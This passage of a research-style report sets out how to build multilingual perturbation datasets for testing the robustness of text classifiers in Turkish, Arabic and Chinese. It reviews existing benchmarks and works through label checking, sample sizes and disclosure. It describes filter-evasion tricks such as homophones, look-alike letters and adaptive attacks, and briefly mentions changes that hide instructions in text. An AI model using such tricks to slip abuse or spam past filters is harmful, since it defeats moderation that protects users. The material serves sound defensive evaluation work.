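| Blocks abuse or illegal offers | Must stay the same | Optional | Optional |
| Blocks phishing or fake reviews | Must stay the same | Usually matters | Matters |
| Sorts ordinary reviews or posts | Must stay the same | Should match what users write | Matters |

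Even for an abuse filter, an altered sentence is a fair test only if its label stays the same. If the alteration makes an insult unreadable, the filter does no harm by letting it through. Chinese homophones in abusive posts are usually fair tests, because readers can sound them out. The tweets with look-alike letters that cut AraBERT's accuracy to 0% are a more doubtful test, because people may not be able to read them either.

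In Turkish, a spammer can use a suffix with the wrong vowel if customers still understand the offer. But a wrong case ending can change who did what to whom, and then the filter is classifying a different message.

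## What should a multilingual perturbation dataset contain?

A perturbation dataset pairs original texts with altered versions and gives the label that human readers chose for each. English has several such datasets. For Turkish, Arabic and Chinese, researchers could reuse parts of existing collections but would have to write many of the altered texts themselves.

### What exists already

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built AdvGLUE, an English set of 4,978 test items for five tasks, including sentiment. They ran automatic attacks against three models and kept only the alterations that fooled all three. For word swaps, they also dropped any text with more than 15% of its words changed. Five people then labelled each remaining text, and they kept it only if at least four chose the original label.

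Few of the altered texts survived the filtering, which cut TextFooler's success rate on film reviews from 95% to 9%. The surviving items were very hard for models. ELECTRA, for example, averaged 93 on the original tasks and 42 on AdvGLUE. But the automatically generated items were selected because BERT and RoBERTa models misclassified them, so a model's AdvGLUE score isn't an estimate of how often an attacker would succeed against that model.

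For their 2025 benchmark of defences, Wang and Lin generated new altered texts for each defended model instead of using a fixed set. They ran two attacks, TextFooler and TextBugger, on English datasets. Both came from the TextAttack library, which has no attacks developed after 2020, so even this recent benchmark provides little evidence about newer ones.

The largest human-checked multilingual set, *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022), covers hate speech. It contains 36,582 short test cases in ten languages, each labelled by three native speakers. Language experts adapted English cases instead of translating them literally, and also wrote spelling tests for particular scripts. The Arabic tests include Arabizi, a way of writing Arabic in Latin letters and digits, and the Chinese tests include homophones, split characters and pinyin.

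Every case in those spelling tests is hateful, which makes the results hard to interpret. A classifier that Röttger and colleagues trained on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese caught 83% of the Arabic cases with repeated letters. It also wrongly flagged about 90% of the Arabic cases that quote hate speech to condemn it. The classifier may therefore have caught the 83% only because it flags most Arabic text on this subject. The set also has no Turkish, and eight of its ten languages are Indo-European.

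SIB-200 and Taxi1500, the topic datasets that Lent attacked, cover 205 and 1,502 languages but contain no altered texts. Their test sets have only 204 and 111 texts per language, so the margin of error on an accuracy near 50% is about 7 points for SIB-200 and 9 for Taxi1500.

Among recent datasets, *TokSuite* comes closest to what is needed. It has about 5,000 items in English, Turkish, Farsi, Chinese and Italian, with altered versions that native speakers wrote to suit each language. For example, the Turkish items include text typed on an English keyboard, where *ş* becomes *s*, and the Farsi items add or omit optional vowel marks. With typing errors and similar noise, models lose an average of 21% of their accuracy in the four non-English languages, compared with 15% in English.

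The main part of *TokSuite* comes from only 40 questions, written in English and translated by native speakers. The model has to complete simple facts, such as "The capital of France is", so the questions can't show whether it misreads a complaint or an insult.

Other recent datasets are narrower. *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026) translates an English collection of altered maths problems directly into Bangla. Both versions have the same changes, so the two languages are easy to compare, but the dataset leaves out changes that exist only in Bangla. *CEAID* (2025) describes MULTITuDE, a set of news articles in 11 languages for testing detectors of machine-written text. Researchers later tried ten ways of disguising the articles, and replacing letters with look-alikes from other alphabets worked especially well.

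### Which languages do the toolkits cover?

Toolkits such as TextAttack and OpenAttack generate altered texts on demand. Both support English and Chinese, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024). TextAttack users can add languages, and Morris and colleagues describe a French attack that takes its synonyms from a French WordNet. The Tibetan team behind the 2024 paper had no such resources and built its own system, in which people help produce the altered texts.

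Gui, Wang and colleagues (2021) call their toolkit, *TextFlint*, multilingual, but it covered only English and Chinese at release. It has 80 kinds of change, and people rated examples of each for grammar and plausibility. *NL-Augmenter* (2021) collected 117 kinds of change from volunteers, mostly for English. Five are specifically for Chinese, including typing errors in pinyin, and one makes typing errors in Indian languages. None is specifically for Turkish or Arabic.

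The newest toolkit, *perturber* (Tran, 2026), also assumes English. Its 68 changes include swapping in WordNet synonyms and switching from American to British spelling. Another removes accents from letters, which rarely matters in English but in Turkish would turn *ön oda* ("front room") into *on oda* ("ten rooms").

For typing errors, Zhao and colleagues have released MulTypo as a Python package. For grammar, the most useful model is the tool for writing test questions in *Empowering Cross-lingual Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with Typological Features* (Hlavnova and Ruder, 2023), which fills templates in 12 languages so that the words agree. In the French template for "Juliette is tall", the adjective takes its gender from the name, giving *Juliette est grande* and *Julien est grand*.

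Hlavnova and Ruder's tool can inflect words automatically in 55 languages, but its accuracy ranges from over 90% in many of them to 23% in Arabic. They listed the inflected forms by hand for their own experiments. An Arabic perturbation dataset would need the same manual work or a much better generator.

### Choosing languages and texts

A list of the ten most widely spoken languages would be mostly Indo-European and would leave out Turkish, Korean and Japanese. It would be better to choose languages that differ in both word formation and script, and then prefer those with more speakers. One possible set is:

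| Word formation | Languages | Scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Little inflection, no spaces between words | Mandarin, Thai | Chinese characters, Thai |
| Chains of suffixes | Turkish, Korean, Japanese | Latin, Hangul, mixed Japanese script |
| Roots and patterns | Arabic, Amharic | Arabic, Ethiopic |
| Endings that mark several things at once | Russian, Hindi | Cyrillic, Devanagari |
| Few endings | English, for comparison | Latin |

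Most rows have at least two languages with different scripts, which helps separate the effects of grammar from those of script. If a classifier handles altered suffixes badly in Turkish, Korean and Japanese, grammar is a likely cause, whereas failure in only one of them is more likely to come from the script or a shortage of training text. Amharic is worth including, though it has fewer speakers than most of the others, because Lent cites evidence that people already exploit models' weakness in it to spread harmful content.

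The source texts should come from people writing in their own language. Lent points out that translated text tends to be simpler than original text and therefore easier for models. Translations from English also contain few of the relevant features, such as dialect spellings in Arabic or ambiguous suffixes in Turkish. But original texts differ between languages, so a lower score in Turkish could mean only that the Turkish reviews were harder. Matching the texts by type, length and mix of labels would reduce this problem, and a small extra set of translated texts would provide a check.

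Dataset builders should also clean texts only lightly. Alajmi and colleagues removed emojis, punctuation and numbers from their Arabic tweets before altering them, although an emoji may be the clearest sign of a tweet's sentiment. A new Arabic set should also include some texts with diacritics, which their tweets lacked, so that researchers can measure what a classifier loses when a defence strips them.

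### A shared core and local changes

Three kinds of change make sense in every language: synonyms, paraphrases and typing errors. They allow comparisons between languages, although people have to adapt them to each one. A Turkish synonym needs the right suffixes, for instance, and a Chinese typing error often begins with a slip in the pinyin. Each language then needs some changes of its own:

| Turkish | Arabic | Chinese |
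|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing suffix | Broken agreement | Homophone |
| Plain letters for dotted or hooked ones, as in *s* for *ş* | Added diacritics or changed dots | Homophone of a polyphonic character |
| Colloquial spelling, as in *geliyom* for *geliyorum* ("I'm coming") | Dialect spelling or Arabizi | Look-alike or split character |

The dataset should put polyphonic characters in a separate category from other homophones. Otherwise, a defence could do well on homophones overall and still fail on the polyphonic ones.

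The dataset needs writers from different regions to supply dialect spellings. *TokSuite* credits ten people for its Farsi dialect data, each for a different regional variety, so this is practical even for a small team. Arabic records should name the dialect so that its speakers can check the text.

The dataset should include the original of every altered text, so that evaluators can separate the effect of the change from the difficulty of the text. Each kind of change should also appear with every label, so that a classifier can't score well just by flagging odd spellings.

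The set should also contain some small edits that change the label, such as changing *beğendim* ("I liked it") to *beğenmedim* ("I didn't like it"). Without such pairs, a defence that ignores endings would score well.

### Three sample records

These made-up records show what the dataset could store for each pair. Each cell lists the readers' votes in the same order.

| Field | Turkish | Arabic | Chinese |
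|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Kitabın öyküsünü çok beğendim. | الفندق نظيف والخدمة ممتازة | 这家银行的服务很好。 |
| Altered text | Kitabın hikâyesini çok beğendim. | الفندق نظيف والخدمة ممتاز | 这家银航的服务很好。 |
| English meaning | "I liked the book's story very much." | "The hotel is clean and the service is excellent." | "This bank's service is very good." |
| Variety and text type | Standard Turkish, book review | Modern Standard Arabic, hotel review | Mandarin in simplified characters, customer review |
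| Lemma | *öykü* → *hikâye* (both "story") | ممتاز ("excellent"), unchanged | 银行 ("bank"), miswritten as 银航 |
| Grammatical features | Singular, "its", object case; unchanged | Feminine singular → masculine singular | None marked |
| Reading | As spelled | *mumtāza* → *mumtāz* | *yínháng*, unchanged; 行 can also be *xíng* |
| Kind of change | Synonym | Broken agreement | Homophone of a polyphonic character |
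| Maker of the change | Generator, corrected by a speaker | Speaker | Speaker |
| Label of the original | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Label votes, altered text | Positive, positive | Positive, positive | Positive, positive |
| Same meaning? | Yes, yes | Yes, yes | Yes, no, yes |
| Checked label | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Set | Training | Test | Test |

In the Turkish record, the lemma changes and the features stay the same, although vowel harmony turns the suffixes *-sünü* into *-sini*. In the Arabic record, the lemma stays the same but the gender changes, so the adjective no longer agrees with the feminine noun *khidma*, "service". A researcher could use the lemma and feature fields to find every pair in any of the languages where only the grammar changed.

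The reading field matters most in Chinese, where it shows which homophones are fair replacements. In Arabic, it gives the vowels that the writing leaves out.

One Chinese reader thought the meaning had changed. This is understandable because 航 also appears in airlines' short names, so 银航 could look like one. A third reader settled the question, but the record includes all three votes. Röttger and colleagues also publish every vote, so other researchers can remove doubtful cases or apply a stricter rule.

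Hlavnova and Ruder use the UniMorph project's codes for grammatical features, which cover 23 categories, such as gender and number, and over 212 values. Using the same codes in every language would let one program search the whole dataset. The codes didn't cover everything, so Hlavnova and Ruder added their own, such as one for the first sound of an Italian noun, which determines its article. A team working on Turkish might add one for the last vowel of the stem.

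### Training on some changes and testing on others

A defence trained on homophones should do well on homophones, so testing whether it has learned anything broader requires kinds of change that were absent from training. Most existing work doesn't separate performance on the kinds of change used in training from performance on new ones. *destroR* found that training on all its kinds of attack together made every attack on Bangla classifiers less successful, but it tested on those same attacks.

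Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, found that the benefit of such training can depend on the attack. They trained a language model to undo changes to its instructions, using AdvMix, their set of 2,900 altered English texts paired with the originals. Under TextFooler, the untrained model lost 12.5% of its accuracy even after trying to repair the instructions, while the trained model lost 7.2%. Under an attack that misspells words, the trained model did slightly worse, losing 3.0% instead of 1.5%. Part of AdvMix comes from AdvGLUE, which includes TextFooler's alterations, so TextFooler wasn't a new kind of attack for the trained model.

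A simple design is to hold out one kind of change at a time. With six kinds in each language, researchers train a defence on five, test it on the sixth, and repeat until they have tested on every kind. The six training runs take little compute for a small classifier. The held-out kind should differ in substance from those used in training. After training on homophones, testing on split characters is much more informative than testing on another list of homophones.

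All versions of a text have to stay in the same set, or the classifier could recognise test texts from its training data. AdvGLUE divides the originals into sets first, then puts each altered version in the same set as its original.

The training set should cover every language. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) added texts with small edits that change the label, either in English only or in all the languages. The multilingual additions generally made classifiers more robust on SIB-200. On sentence pairs, results were mixed, with a loss in English but clear gains in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili.

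### How many pairs?

Suppose that researchers want to know a classifier's accuracy on one kind of change in one language to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The worst case is an accuracy of 50%, which requires

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 385$$

pairs. Ten languages with six kinds of change have 60 such cells, so the test set needs $60 \times 385 = 23{,}100$ pairs. With two readers for each, that makes 46,200 judgements.

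The real number will be higher because some altered texts will fail the check. For AdvGLUE, Wang and colleagues used readers' answers to reject about 50% to 70% of the texts that had passed the automatic filters. At a rejection rate of 60%, the new dataset would need about 57,750 candidates and 115,500 judgements. Labelling 3,850 originals twice would add 7,700 judgements. Röttger and colleagues collected about 110,000 judgements from more than 120 people, so a project of this size is feasible. Texts that speakers write by hand should also fail less often than texts from an automatic attack.

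A margin of 5 points is enough to find serious weaknesses but not to rank similar models. A margin of 2 points would need 2,401 pairs per cell, or about 144,000 in total. Matched originals help here, because researchers can compare a classifier's answers on the same text before and after the change. Let $b$ be the share of texts where a right answer becomes wrong, and $c$ the share where a wrong answer becomes right. Accuracy falls by $b - c$, with a standard error of

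$$\sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b - c)^2}{n}}.$$

If accuracy falls from 90% to 78% because $b$ is 15% and $c$ is 3%, the margin of error on the 12-point fall is about 4.1 points. If the two groups contained different texts, it would be about 5.1 points.

The calculation assumes 385 different originals in each cell. Making many versions of a few originals is cheaper but gives much less information, because a classifier that misunderstands a text tends to misunderstand all its versions. For example, 40 questions with 20 versions each make 800 items. If the correlation between results for the same question is 0.3, those items are worth only about

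$$\frac{800}{1 + 19 \times 0.3} \approx 119$$

independent ones, and the margin is 9 points instead of 3.5.

One original can still appear in several cells, for example once with a synonym and once with a typing error, but a text that suits every kind of change may be hard to find. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) aimed for 250 sentences in each of five languages and required each sentence to work in every test. Turkish fell well short, partly because tokenisers split its words into too many pieces for the method. Collecting extra originals in each language and letting the cells use different ones would be safer.

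### How should researchers report results?

Average accuracy across languages can hide a failure in one of them. If a classifier has 85% accuracy in nine languages and 40% in the tenth, its average is still 80.5%. Reports should therefore give the accuracy for the worst language beside the average, along with a table of results for every language and kind of change.

The worst result is partly due to chance, though. With 385 texts per language and a true accuracy of 80% in all ten languages, the lowest measured accuracy would still be about 3 points too low on average. A margin of error beside each figure would help readers judge how much of a low score could be chance. *TokSuite* calculates such margins by resampling its items 10,000 times. Items that share an original should be kept together in the resampling.

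Accuracy on unaltered text has to appear beside every robustness figure. *TokSuite* reports the relative fall,

$$\frac{\text{accuracy on originals} - \text{accuracy on altered texts}}{\text{accuracy on originals}},$$

which is useful for comparing models of different ability, as long as none of them is guessing. To avoid that, *TokSuite* uses questions that most of its models answer correctly. Wang and Lin left some large language models out of their benchmark for a similar reason, because the models did badly on the unaltered texts.

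Reports should also give $b$ and $c$ separately. When Tran replaced words with commonly confused ones, such as "their" with "there", around 50 of each model's answers changed, but overall accuracy hardly moved because the new mistakes and accidental corrections roughly cancelled out.

For security, a stricter score is the share of texts that a classifier labels correctly in every version, since an attacker needs only one version that fools it. If a classifier is 90% accurate on each of six kinds of change and its errors are independent, it labels all six versions correctly for only 53% of texts.

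Even this score comes from a fixed list of changes, so researchers should also test a defence with adaptive attacks designed to defeat it. Wang and Lin's measures are suitable for reporting the results: accuracy under attack, attack success rate, and average number of queries per attack. Researchers should also state how many queries the attacker could make and which kinds of change they could use.

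A failed attack doesn't always mean that a model is robust. Wang and Lin cite work on an "illusion of robustness" in overconfident models. If a model gives almost every text a score near 100%, removing an important word barely changes the score, so an attack such as TextFooler can't identify which words to change, even though the model may be no less fragile. An adaptive attacker might get around this by magnifying the tiny differences between scores, or by finding altered texts that fool a similar model and reusing them.

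### Should the altered texts be real or generated?

As the Chinese collections show, real disguises are more varied than generated ones but rarely come with the undisguised text. Real collections also contain many examples of common tricks and few of rare ones. Generated changes are easier to balance, but templates can make them very artificial. About 89% of Röttger and colleagues' cases come from templates, and the cases average only 8.5 words.

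Asking people to write the changes by hand is a compromise, but Wang and colleagues warn that writers tend to take shortcuts, which limits the variety. A better method for part of the dataset would be to collect real altered texts and ask speakers to restore the standard wording, which creates the missing originals. The test set should use as many of these pairs as possible, while generated texts can fill rare categories and most of the training set.

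### Should the test stay fixed?

A fixed set lets everyone compare models on the same checked texts, but it gets easier as developers learn its contents. A generator can produce new texts for every model. *Brittlebench* (2026) takes this approach by altering existing benchmarks. Scores fell by up to about 21%, and changes in wording accounted for up to half of the variation in performance.

Results from generators can also be hard to compare. Tran notes that each study tends to write its own version of a change such as "typos", so results with the same name may measure different things. *perturber* gives each change one definition and a seed, a number that fixes the random choices. The same input then produces the same output, except for the 16 changes that rely on a language model, such as paraphrases.

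*The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) deals with random variation by running the same change several times and measuring how similar the model rankings are across runs. If the rankings differ a lot, one run is not enough.

However, no generator can guarantee that an altered text keeps its correct label, and if the generator is rerun for each model, nobody has checked the new texts. The fixed, human-checked set should therefore provide the main results. A seeded generator can supply new texts for a second test, with speakers of the language checking a random sample from each run. If a model does much better on the fixed set than on new texts of the same kind, its developers may have trained it on the fixed set.

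### One shared dataset or many national ones?

A shared dataset makes results comparable across languages, but its organisers may not know that Turkish writers drop dots from letters or that Arabic writers use Arabizi (Arabic written in Latin letters and numerals). Local teams know how people write in their own languages. *destroR*, for example, released its own attacks and data for Bangla. However, separate projects choose different tasks, limits and checks, so their results are hard to compare.

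*HateCheckHIn* (2022) suggests a way to combine the two. It took 28 tests from the English HateCheck and added six for Hindi text that mixes languages. All the models did very badly on the six new tests, and a direct translation of the English set would have missed these failures. According to the paper, the six tests should suit other Indian languages too.

National teams building a multilingual perturbation dataset could share the record format, the three core changes and the rules for checking labels. Each team would choose its own texts and write its local changes.

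### How much should be public?

Publishing a collection of altered texts that fool classifiers could help spammers, but it may add little to what they know, since many of the Chinese and Arabic tricks come from people who already use them. Defenders need examples to train on, and small teams are unlikely to collect enough themselves. These are reasons to publish the training set, the record format and the code for common changes.

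The case for keeping some of the test set private is stronger. AdvGLUE publishes a tenth of its items and hides the rest, so researchers have to upload their models for testing. Hiding items makes it harder to train on the answers, but also prevents outsiders from finding wrong labels. The organisers could replace part of the hidden set each year and publish the items they remove, with all their votes.

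Lists of alterations that defeat a particular company's filter are more useful to attackers than general examples, so researchers should send such lists to the company first and publish them after it has had time to respond. The *perturber* software takes a milder precaution with its most dangerous changes, which hide instructions in a text. It keeps them available for testing defences but labels them as outside its normal scope.

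Copyright can also limit what a project may share. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* publishes its scripts and a list of sentence numbers, and users get the sentences from the original source. This works for stable collections but not for social media posts, which their authors may delete. For those, the organisers would need permission to store the text, or they could ask speakers to write new posts in the same style.
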